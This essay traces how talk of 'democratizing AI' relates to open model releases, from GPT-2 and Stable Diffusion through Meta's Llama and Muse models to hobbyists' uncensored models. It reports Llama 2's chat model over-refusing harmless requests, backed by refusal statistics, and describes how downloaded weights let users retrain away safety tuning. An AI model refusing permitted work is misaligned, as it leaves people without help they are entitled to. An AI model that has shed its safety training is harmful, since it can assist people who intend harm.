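# How the language of democratizing AI shaped open model releases after 2023

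## What "democratizing AI" meant, and how models were released before 2023

AI developers have to decide who may use their models and on what terms. Some keep a model on their own computers and sell access to it, while others put it online for anyone to download. Since 2023 many companies and volunteer groups have chosen to publish their models, and many of them have explained the choice in political terms, saying that it "democratizes AI" or takes power away from a few large laboratories. Both the practice and the phrase are older than that. Microsoft was already promising to "democratize" AI in 2016, and by the end of 2022 two developers had published powerful models in very different ways. OpenAI released the text generator GPT-2 in steps over nine months. Stability AI, a start-up in London, went from a trial with researchers to a public download of the image generator Stable Diffusion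 in about two weeks.

### What a developer publishes

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers called *weights*, or parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text or produces images well. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking its developer. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The weights of a *closed model* stay on the servers of the developer or a partner. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can monitor those requests and cut off a user's access.

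The meaning of "open source" is disputed in AI, though people often apply the term to every downloadable model. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) quotes the definition of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Many downloadable models do not meet this definition.

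*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It takes much less data and computing power than building a model from nothing, and it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. For instance, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews will write a review to match a given star rating. *Safety tuning* is further training that teaches the model to refuse or redirect requests that the developer considers harmful. It changes the weights, and somebody who has the weights can undo the change with more training. Other safeguards are separate software, such as a filter that checks each image before the user sees it, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out.

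Developers usually release two documents with the weights. The *model card* states the model's uses, limits, tests and licence. OpenAI published one with GPT-2, following a format that Mitchell and co-workers had proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The *licence* sets the legal terms. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use as long as people keep the credits and notices. A use-restricted licence also lets people download and change the model, but it forbids listed uses or users. Either kind gives the developer grounds to sue someone who breaks the terms, if the developer can find them, but it can't stop the model from running.

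A developer cannot take back published weights, because every download is a complete copy that keeps working even if the developer deletes the original file, posts a corrected version or tightens the licence on the next model. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a developer can revoke access to a model it hosts, while downloadable models are hard to track for misuse and make it easier for users to disable the safety controls. Solaiman also points out that consumer hardware is unlikely to run the largest models, so being allowed to download one does not mean being able to use it. Because a developer can open a closed model but cannot close it again, much of the early argument was about when to release.

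### Four meanings of one word

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) identified four ways AI companies used the word "democratize."

In the plainest sense, a company democratizes the *use* of AI when it makes AI easier for a wide range of people to use, as Microsoft meant to do by taking it "from the ivory towers" and building it into every application. Low prices and a simple interface are enough for this, so even a closed chatbot on a free website does it fairly well.

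Democratizing *development* means letting more people help design and build AI systems. Published weights matter directly here because outsiders can adapt them to needs the original developer never thought about. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, argued that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese". Seger and colleagues also count education, grants of computing power, and volunteer projects as ways to democratize development. One such project is BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 people built together to work in 46 languages.

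Sharing the *profits* from AI is a separate goal. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. The remedies Seger and colleagues discuss are mostly taxes and pledges. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a firm commits in advance to giving away a meaningful part of its profits if they ever exceed roughly 1% of the world's economic output. Publishing a model's weights does little by itself to spread profits.

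*Governance* covers decisions about whether and how a system should be built, used and shared, and by whom. Democratizing it means giving the people affected some influence over those decisions, through legislation, referendums, public hearings or citizens' assemblies.

These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues use the example of a model that designs drug molecules. Mainly pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from running it, and it can also find new poisons. Suppose a public votes to restrict it to licensed laboratories. The vote would democratize the model's governance but limit its use, and also its development, since outsiders could no longer build on it. A company that published the weights anyway would override the voters, but it could still call the release democratizing in two respectable senses, because it would widen use and development. The public could still benefit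 under the restriction, since people can receive the medicines without having access to the model.

Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first. When a company calls a release democratic, it implies that a democratic process would have chosen the release, but usually nobody has run one. They suggest "broad accessibility" as the more honest phrase when a speaker only means that anyone can have the model. Seger (2024), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, repeats for a general audience that open-sourcing is one way of sharing models, and that sharing models is one way of widening development, which is only a part of democratization.

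This is a good argument against using the word to settle a debate. It is less useful for judging what a developer should have done in 2022, because no public body was taking votes on model releases. The companies that kept their models closed, including Google DeepMind, where one of the five authors worked, had not consulted the public either. The lack of consultation therefore counts about as much against withholding a model as against publishing it. *Democratization language* can then be a neutral term for any statement that a release spreads access to AI, control of it or its profits beyond a few companies.

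### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and the model could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried OpenAI: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and published only a much smaller version, about "8% of the size of the full one" according to MIT Technology Review.

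In May OpenAI gave the approach a name, *staged release*, and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The steps were these:

| 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A template legal agreement for sharing models with research partners |
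| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI reasoned that larger models write more reliably and so are more open to abuse, and that experience with a small model can inform the decision about the next. Before the May release, it considered how easily various users could get coherent text out of each size of model, how soon others would reproduce it, what misuse had turned up and how much demand there was for good uses. OpenAI also wanted to give other people time, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

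Four universities and institutes meanwhile studied the larger models under private agreements. At Cornell, researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to catch 99.9% or more. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

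It is hard to say whether the delay worked, because an absence of misuse is consistent with both a successful precaution and an exaggerated danger. OpenAI knew from the start that others could copy the model, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once the smaller model and its description were public. Larger language models from other developers had appeared by the time of the last step, but OpenAI wrote that it was continuing its plan to give the community a complete test case. The Next Web's *Remember that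 scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates that step to 5 November and gives a fair idea of how the press viewed the danger by then.

The stronger case for staged release is that other developers adopted it. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took the same incremental approach with their news-writing model Grover, and the company AI21 Labs published only a version of its model about as large as the GPT-2 models already public. These decisions began to form a *release norm*, a shared expectation among developers about what a responsible release includes. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes supporting this norm with a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing theirs after an unflattering report. In early 2023, Solaiman wrote that there was still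 no standards body.

Irene Solaiman, lead author on the GPT-2 report, had by then moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, and had put the possible release methods on a scale of six levels. At the first, only the developer can use the system, as with Google's image model Imagen. The second is staged release, as with GPT-2. The third and fourth give people access to the model but not its weights. Hosted models, such as the image generator Midjourney, are used through a chat service or a website, while models such as GPT-3 have a programming interface that lets outside software query them. At the fifth level, the weights can be downloaded but some components, often including the training data, are withheld. At the sixth, every component is released, as with BLOOM. The scale is slightly awkward because staging is a schedule rather than a degree of access (GPT-2 began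 as staged and ended as downloadable), but it shows that there are many options between fully closed and fully open.

Solaiman's record of releases from 2018 to 2022 also shows that limits on access to language models became more common after GPT-2. Models under six billion parameters mostly stayed close to fully open, while large companies tended to close their more powerful models. The systems that stayed open came mainly from small organisations founded on the principle of openness.

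### Stable Diffusion for everyone

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Researchers at the University of Munich and the company Runway led the technical work, and Stability AI supplied the computing power. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* described the "first stage" of the release, which was only for researchers, and reported that more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so people could run it on a home computer, which the announcement called "democratizing image generation".

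Stable Diffusion's release was also nominally staged, but the stages were short. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), just over a thousand researchers received the code in the second week of August 2022. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered a hosted version. The company published the weights for everyone on 22 August. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) contrasted this with OpenAI's rival generator DALL-E, writing that Stability AI "released the whole thing".

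The release carried some restraints. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* lists an OpenRAIL-M licence, which forbids certain harmful uses, and a safety filter that was on by default but that users could adjust. The company made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. DALL-E 2 would not produce images of specific people or of politically sensitive subjects such as Ukraine, but Stable Diffusion produced pictures of Boris Johnson dancing and the Palace of Westminster on fire for the columnist Parmy Olson (Taipei Times, 2022).

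Mostaque told Olson that control of such models should not belong to "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". Elsewhere he warned against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". He answered concerns about harm by arguing that convincing fake images were coming anyway, that people would learn to distrust pictures, and that 99% of users would mean well. He had also consulted people, in a way, since several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on the chat service Discord when it would be safe to release the model.

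Olson was still uneasy about the word "democratizing", because democracy depends on governance and there was little sign of any here. Seger and colleagues similarly observe that Mostaque used the "unelected entity" remark to justify spreading the technology, but that it leaves open who should make so large a decision. Stability AI was also unelected, and the people on Discord had chosen themselves. Seger and colleagues think self-selected groups have only a weak claim to speak for a public.

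The disagreement is about what counts as control. Once the weights are public, no company can tell a user in Kyiv that Ukraine is an off-limits subject, or withdraw the model from a country it would rather not serve. This gives users real power, which Mostaque's critics sometimes overlook. But Stability AI alone made the one-time decision to let the copies exist, and it made that decision for everyone, including the people who would appear in the fake pictures. The power to train the next model also stayed largely where it was. Mostaque told Mercury that nobody could build such models except "the big tech guys" and well-funded entrepreneurs like himself.

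Mostaque also had a commercial reason to release models openly. In the Weights & Biases interview *Emad Mostaque*, he called open models "a great business model" as well as essential for closing the digital divide. Stability AI planned to give away general models and charge large companies for versions customised to their own archives. A model it made from Bollywood music, for example, would not need to be open. Two months after releasing Stable Diffusion, the company celebrated a $101 million funding round. By then, more than 200,000 people had downloaded the code, according to New York Times reporting reprinted in *A Coming-Out Party for Stable Diffusion Image Generator and Generative A.I.* The commercial motive doesn't make Mostaque insincere. Fortune (2024) reported that when he resigned in March 2024, after quarrels with investors, he said he would work on the concentration of power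 in AI. But his stated principles and his business interests both favoured open release, so we can't tell from the decision alone which of them led to it.

### Three tests

Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that the stories people tell about AI, including democratization, shape how others design, use and regulate it. That may well be true, but companies may also choose a release strategy for commercial reasons and pick the words afterwards. Foster calls this commercial motive "strategic market openness". Three questions help distinguish these explanations.

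1. Does a release document give democratization as the reason for a specific choice?
2. Did practice change after the language appeared?
3. Do developers who use the same language choose differently?

A stated reason has to be tied to a specific decision. In its launch announcement, Stability AI links "democratizing" to a model small enough for home computers, and in interviews Mostaque links the idea to publishing the weights. The company gives no such reason for the licence or the adjustable filter in its public release post, where it explains that the filter removes images the user may not want. So even for the most vocal democratizer of 2022, the language accounts for one decision and leaves others unexplained. A stated reason can also be a pretext, so documents alone won't settle why the company made its choices.

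GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion, both released before 2023, provide a baseline for judging later releases. Neither had safety tuning. OpenAI's precaution was to release GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Stability AI relied on a licence and a removable filter, and its staged release took about two weeks. The early record gives little reason to expect that talk of democratization leads developers to release models more openly. OpenAI began in 2015 with the aim of democratizing AI, as Olson notes, but went on to disclose less and less about its new systems. Seger and colleagues describe a surge in talk of democratization in the couple of years before their paper, the same years in which Solaiman's timeline shows a sharp rise in closed systems. Where a later release is more open, a competitor's move or a change in the market may explain it just as well as anything the developer said.

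Comparing developers who use similar language is probably the most informative of the three comparisons, and Stability AI's own releases can be compared in this way. In November 2022, three months after its first public release, the company released Stable Diffusion 2.0 under the same chief executive and restricted sexual images. Fortune (2022) reported Mostaque's explanation that a model able to produce both children and pornography was asking for disaster, so one of them had to be removed. The company also changed how the model handled artists and celebrities, and Fortune thought it reasonable to assume that fear of lawsuits played a part. Stability AI's belief in open models had not stopped it from restricting one. Some users accused it of censorship, an unusual complaint about what a company leaves out of a free product, but perhaps an understandable one if the company has been telling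 them that the technology belongs to the people.

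## Meta's Llama models, 2023 to 2026

Meta released its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023, six months after Stable Diffusion. Over the next three and a half years, it opened its models further, closed its newest one, and then opened some again. Its leaders talked about widening access to AI throughout. Because their language stayed roughly constant while the releases changed, Meta is a good case for separating the effect of that language on releases from the effect of business interests.

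### LLaMA and its application form

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta had trained fairly small models on a great deal of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words), so they needed little computing power to run for what they could do. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented this as help for researchers without large computing facilities, "further democratizing access in this important, fast-changing field". Willison's *Introducing LLaMA* highlighted a more concrete version of this claim from the research paper. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at a tenth of the size, and its developers believed it would help "democratize the access and study of LLMs" because it could run on a single graphics processor.

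Meta explained only its choice of model size this way. The company wrote that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, but people had to apply for access. Meta would grant it case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, under a noncommercial research licence. It said this was to maintain integrity and prevent misuse. In Seger and colleagues' terms, Meta was democratizing AI development for people with an eligible affiliation.

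Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a Facebook post that Meta was "committed to this open model of research" (BigDATAwire, *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers*, 2023). Fortune (2023) described the company as trying to create a buzz for its own technology while attention was on Google and Microsoft.

Within a week, somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Somebody else proposed adding the link to Meta's download instructions to save the company bandwidth. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that carried the files or tools for fetching them, but this only made the weights slightly harder to find. Meta kept its application process and defended it as a balance between responsibility and openness.

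The leak exposed a weakness in limiting access to approved users. Meta could choose who got the first copies, but any of those people could then pass the files on. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a one-in-500 chance of doing so, the chance of no leak would have been only about 14%. A leak was much less likely with GPT-2, which OpenAI shared with four research partners. Meta wanted LLaMA to reach researchers around the world, but each person it approved made a leak more likely.

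The licence restricted use of the weights somewhat more effectively than the access gate did. A company with lawyers would hesitate to build a product on weights it had no right to sell, even if its engineers already had copies, though anonymous hobbyists had much less to fear from violating the licence.

In June 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, and asked how it had assessed the risks beforehand. They also complained that LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, a request ChatGPT declined. This was unsurprising, since Meta had trained LLaMA only to predict text and had given it no safety tuning. Tighter approval of access might have prevented the leak, but Meta would still have needed safety tuning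 to make the model refuse such requests.

### The hobbyists and the Google memo

People who now had LLaMA quickly began building on it. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran it on an ordinary MacBook. Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did.

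In May, an internal memo by a Google engineer leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The engineer argued that volunteers were solving problems in weeks that Google still considered unsolved, because cheap fine-tuning let each of them build on the last person's improvement. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) quotes the engineer's advice that Google should "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us". The engineer thought Meta had benefited most, because the volunteers were improving Meta's leaked model and Meta could use their improvements in its own products without paying for them.

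The memo was one employee's opinion, and it exaggerated how far the hobbyists had come. That same month, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested models like Alpaca and found that they copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters but improved little in factual accuracy or on tasks missing from the imitation data. Its point about Meta is harder to dismiss. Until then, openness could look like a sacrifice a company made for the sake of science. The memo described how a company might benefit from giving its model away. It framed that benefit as owning an ecosystem, which is close to the opposite of taking power from large companies.

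### Safety tuning in Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and dropped the noncommercial condition. Almost any business could use the model for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. With the release, Meta published a statement of support from academics, investors and executives, who wrote that open innovation gives everyone a stake in how AI develops and exposes the technology to scrutiny.

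Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote more frankly that "openness isn't altruism", in a passage that Osborne quotes. Clegg said Meta believed that openness was in its own interest and led to better products and faster innovation. Clegg also argued that outside developers would find problems that a team working alone would take much longer to notice, so Llama 2 would become "safer and better" through the wisdom of crowds.

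Meta didn't leave safety to the crowd, though. It published two versions of each Llama 2 model: a base version, which only continued text, and a chat version with heavy safety tuning. The Llama 2 paper describes three stages in that tuning:

1. Annotators wrote risky requests together with safe answers, and the model trained on these pairs.
2. Annotators compared pairs of the model's answers and marked the safer one. Meta used their choices to train a second model that scored answers for safety, and then adjusted the chat model to earn higher scores. A separate scorer rated helpfulness, since the most helpful answer and the safest one can differ.
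3. The developers put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of risky requests, collected the more careful answers that resulted, and trained the model to give such answers without the instruction.

More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, also tried to provoke harmful answers from Llama 2. On a standard test of hateful text about minority groups, the largest base model produced toxic output about a quarter of the time, while the tuned version almost never did. Meta trained the models between January and July 2023, so the senators' letter probably arrived too late to have prompted any of this safety work.

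Users soon complained that the chat model refused harmless requests, such as how to kill a process (stop a program) on a Linux computer. Meta's researchers had already found that adding safety examples made the model wrongly refuse only about one in 2,000 ordinary requests, but many more of those that sounded alarming. One test case was a question about "Christmas crack", a sweet.

Llama 2 was one of the most over-cautious chat models of 2023, although it came from the company that talked most about openness. That year, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested how often chat models refuse safe requests, using XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 that are actually unsafe. With Meta's default instructions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 refused far fewer. Removing the default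 instructions considerably reduced Llama 2's refusals, and Meta soon stopped recommending them. The researchers chose safe prompts that were likely to be refused, so an ordinary user would have seen a rate much lower than 38%.

One plausible explanation is that an open release puts pressure on safety tuning, because Meta had only one chance to build precautions into the weights, whereas OpenAI could keep correcting GPT-4 after its launch. Senators had also just criticized Meta for having no precautions. But the refusals affected only people who used the chat version as Meta shipped it. Anyone could avoid them by starting from the base version or retraining the chat version until it stopped refusing, and hobbyists promptly did.

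### Zuckerberg's promise and its revision

Zuckerberg made the fullest case for this policy on 23 July 2024, in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. It accompanied Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. His political argument was that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and spread the benefits of AI around the world. He also predicted that they would overtake closed models as Linux had overtaken its rivals, and argued that open models were safer because outsiders could inspect them.

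Much of Zuckerberg's essay, however, was about business. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he wanted to be sure that no competitor could do the same to Meta in AI. He wrote that developers, too, wanted models that a supplier couldn't change or take away. He also explained that Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make its money by selling access to models, so it could give Llama away without losing revenue. This implies that Meta might end the policy if it came to depend on selling such access, although Zuckerberg did not draw that conclusion.

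A year later Meta still talked about empowering individuals, but its promise of open releases was weaker. In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a memo on "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability that helps each person pursue their own goals. He warned that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which Fortune (2025) read as a sign that the company might scale back. He cited the risks of advanced AI. That concern may have been sincere, since losing control of a model that can help design a weapon would be worse than losing control of LLaMA. But Meta was also rebuilding its AI work from scratch after users gave its latest Llama models a lukewarm reception, and the fortune it had spent on catching up gave it other reasons to keep the results to itself.

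### Muse

The rebuilt operation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, produced a new family of models called Muse. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced that the first model was available through Meta's website and app, with a private trial for selected software developers. Meta did not publish the model's weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, but also reported Zuckerberg's promise that the family would include new open source models, a promise Meta began to keep four months later.

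| Date in 2026 | Model | How people could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta's website and app, and a private trial for developers |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Free download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Meta's programming interface and its coding product |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Download under Meta's own licence, with commercial limits |

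Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes Glimmer as a small model distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate the larger model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed its "clean" licence as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". The far larger Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta had promised in August to open it "in coming weeks", Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. By the time the weights came out, Meta already had a version 1.3, and three days earlier Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced the Wonder series as the company's "most capable models".

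It is therefore fairly clear that Meta publishes small models and slightly older large ones, and keeps the weights of its best models private. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta's AI work, said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This looks a lot like staged release, with a hosted version first and the weights later, though Meta doesn't use the term.

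Meta also treated the open version as a separate safety problem. In its safety report on the original Muse Spark, Meta (2026) found the risks acceptable "for release in Meta AI", its own assistant, partly because of the safeguards around the model. Those safeguards are not included when somebody downloads the weights. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta reported giving the open version extra safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations". It reported strong results, but these can't show how the model behaves after a user has retrained it.

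The application form has also partly returned. Mixpeek, a company that sells search software, describes the model as gated on Hugging Face, so users have to share their contact details and accept conditions before they can download it. To run it, Meta recommends two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, and presents this as the freedom to run advanced models at home. Meta had based its earlier claim that LLaMA would help democratize AI on the model's ability to run on a single graphics processor.

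### Superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg's language grew more ambitious in the same months. On the day of the Glimmer release, he argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the main danger from AI is concentrated power, and that the remedy is to give everyone superintelligence. In one of the thought experiments, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity, because a tool that finds weaknesses in software can also fix them, and he expected defenders to have more computing power than attackers.

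The lawyer example works because a lawsuit has two sides and a judge. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where one attacker may need to succeed only once and a defence may take years. Zuckerberg admits that there is little history to guide predictions here. He proposes in the essay that governments control dangerous materials and that Meta adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That plan is reasonable for a model on Meta's servers, but if the weights were already published, Meta could adjust only the next release.

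A second difficulty is that Zuckerberg mostly promises access to a service, in the form of free or cheap personal agents for billions of people. In Seger and colleagues' terms, this democratizes use. But Meta could still change or withdraw an agent that a billion people may rely on, which it couldn't do if it had published the weights. The argument about concentration therefore most strongly supports publishing the weights of the best model, which Meta doesn't do. The essay commits the company only to releasing "some open source models".

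Zuckerberg was harder on other laboratories, criticizing those that train advanced models and then don't release them at all, in an interview reported in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. Meta does better, because customers can use Muse Wonder, but "release" now means something much weaker than it did in 2024.

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg objects to developers who use safety tuning to enforce their own values. He gives the example of a rival's model that wouldn't help write a letter to parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He argues that an agent should share its user's goals, within legal and safety boundaries. Two months later, Meta gave its largest open model more safety training than the hosted version had. These positions are compatible, since a developer can object to refusals like the one over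 the letter and still want a model to refuse help with nerve gas. But the language of empowerment would have justified a much more permissive model than the one Meta released.

Zuckerberg wrote that no single person should decide how to deploy superintelligence, and he gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check each release against them. This limits the power of a chief executive who controls the company, but it isn't democratic in the sense Seger and colleagues meant, because the people affected by a release don't choose Meta's directors.

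### What Meta gained

Meta's executives have been unusually open in public about how the company's free products make it money. Zuckerberg told shareholders that the wide use of PyTorch, Meta's free software for building AI models, had "been very valuable for us", because Meta could easily adopt outside research that used it. When Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, he denied that it was publishing its models out of altruism and said that the more people used Llama, the faster "the flywheel" would spin and improve it. Osborne quotes both remarks.

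To find out whether such motives are typical, Osborne examined 43 cases in which companies donated AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software projects. Osborne read the companies' technical pitches and later blog posts, sent out a questionnaire and interviewed people involved. The companies hoped to attract outside contributors, cut development costs and influence industry standards. Individual developers inside the companies had often championed the donations, and developers can have social reasons of their own, so a company may have more than one motive. Some of the people who worked on Llama may well have believed in democratizing AI, while the executives who approved the budget were concerned about Apple.

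The study covers donated software, which differs from published weights because a company that donates a project gives up control over it. Meta did this with PyTorch. Osborne cites another study, which found that Meta contributed less after the donation and chip makers contributed more, but total activity didn't rise. Chip makers had presumably been wary of investing in software that one company could redirect at will. Meta never donated Llama in this way. Outsiders could change their own copies, but Meta alone decided what the next Llama would be, under what licence, and eventually whether there would be one.

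The commercial account also explains the timing better. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could afford openness because it didn't sell access to its models. By 2026 it was selling access through a programming interface and a coding subscription, and it kept its best models closed. It could still undercut its rivals. As *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out, Meta can subsidize its models with advertising revenue, while other laboratories depend on what customers pay them. Cheap or free models hurt those laboratories more than they hurt Meta. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, noted that Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay never mentions advertising.

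On business grounds alone, Meta might have kept its models closed after April 2026, but it released open ones in August. One explanation is that Zuckerberg had promised open models so often and so publicly that breaking the promise would have lost the company goodwill among developers. If so, the language of democratizing AI did constrain Meta a little. National competition is at least as good an explanation. Fortune (2026) described the August releases as an answer to the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models were getting close to the best American ones, and Wang told reporters that the centre of open AI development must stay in the United States. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable *US* open-weight model, which didn't rule out a more capable one from another country.

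## Uncensored models and the argument from ownership

Hobbyists were retraining chat models to remove their refusals even before Llama 2 came out. They call the results *uncensored models*. Eric Hartford argued for them in *Uncensored Models* in May 2023. He was a software engineer who had worked at Microsoft, and he had just released several of these models himself.

The refusals Hartford objected to came from ChatGPT. Meta's original LLaMA had no safety tuning, but other developers had turned it into chat models such as Vicuna and WizardLM by training it on ChatGPT's answers, which included refusals. Hartford gives an example from WizardLM's training data, in which the "AI assistant" won't hide a message in a list of quotations about success because that would be espionage. Probably nobody working on WizardLM had decided that it should refuse such requests. Hartford could fairly complain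 that OpenAI's rules were spreading to models the company had nothing to do with.

He calls those rules "alignment", a word he uses both for refusals and for what he sees as ChatGPT's liberal slant. He doesn't reject them altogether, writing that it is "unarguably a good thing" for a public chatbot to resist dangerous questions and that teaching people to make bombs is not a worthy goal. He disputes who should add the rules and where they should be added.

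### Other people's values, and novelists

Hartford's argument from culture is that ChatGPT follows American popular culture and law, while other countries, and factions within each country, are entitled to models of their own. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he writes, naming Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. Mostaque had made much the same argument about the Vietnamese.

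This is a good reason to have many differently tuned models instead of letting one company's tuning become everybody's. But a model that refuses nothing doesn't represent Muslim values any better than ChatGPT does. The argument also has little to do with the most serious refusals, since neither Democrats nor Republicans want a chatbot that helps people poison a reservoir. One reader asked in the comments how Hartford could recognize a biased answer without replacing it with his own bias. The question is fair, because anyone who removes a slant needs some idea of what a neutral answer looks like.

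Hartford's argument from legitimate uses is stronger. A novelist may need characters who murder and torture, as in *Game of Thrones*, and erotic role-play is legal. Llama 2's refusals soon provided better examples than his. *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally*, a page by Ollama, which makes a program for running models at home, compares the official chat model with an uncensored version. When asked for a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo", the official model declined on the grounds that extremely spicy condiments are not safe, while the uncensored one listed the ingredients.

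Hartford also defends curiosity, since wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. That's true, but the model gives the same answer to the curious person and the bomb builder. Suppose 100,000 people ask and one of them intends harm. If the answer adds nothing to what a library offers, a refusal annoys 99,999 people and protects nobody. If it would substantially help someone kill thousands, stopping that one person may matter more than answering all the others. So the argument depends on how much the answer helps, which Hartford doesn't discuss. A hobbyist's model in 2023 probably helped very little, but that becomes less reassuring as models improve. A developer can also stop a model from refusing harmless requests, such as questions about mayonnaise, without removing all its refusals.

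### "It's my computer"

The best-known part of the essay is about property. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford writes. He says his toaster, car, lighter and knife all do what he wants, and asks why a model on his own machine should decide whether to answer him. Thompson (2023) quoted his line "This is about ownership and control" in a New York Times article on the free-speech debate over who should moderate chatbots.

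The argument from ownership is strong when only the owner is at risk. Adults may read alarming books at home, and it's hard to see why a conversation with a program should be different. The argument is much weaker when other people are at risk. Owning a printer doesn't entitle anyone to counterfeit money, and manufacturers build many colour copiers so that they won't reproduce banknotes, which few owners seem to resent. The car is an especially awkward example for the argument, because its driver needs a licence, a number plate and usually insurance, and its manufacturer has to meet safety standards.

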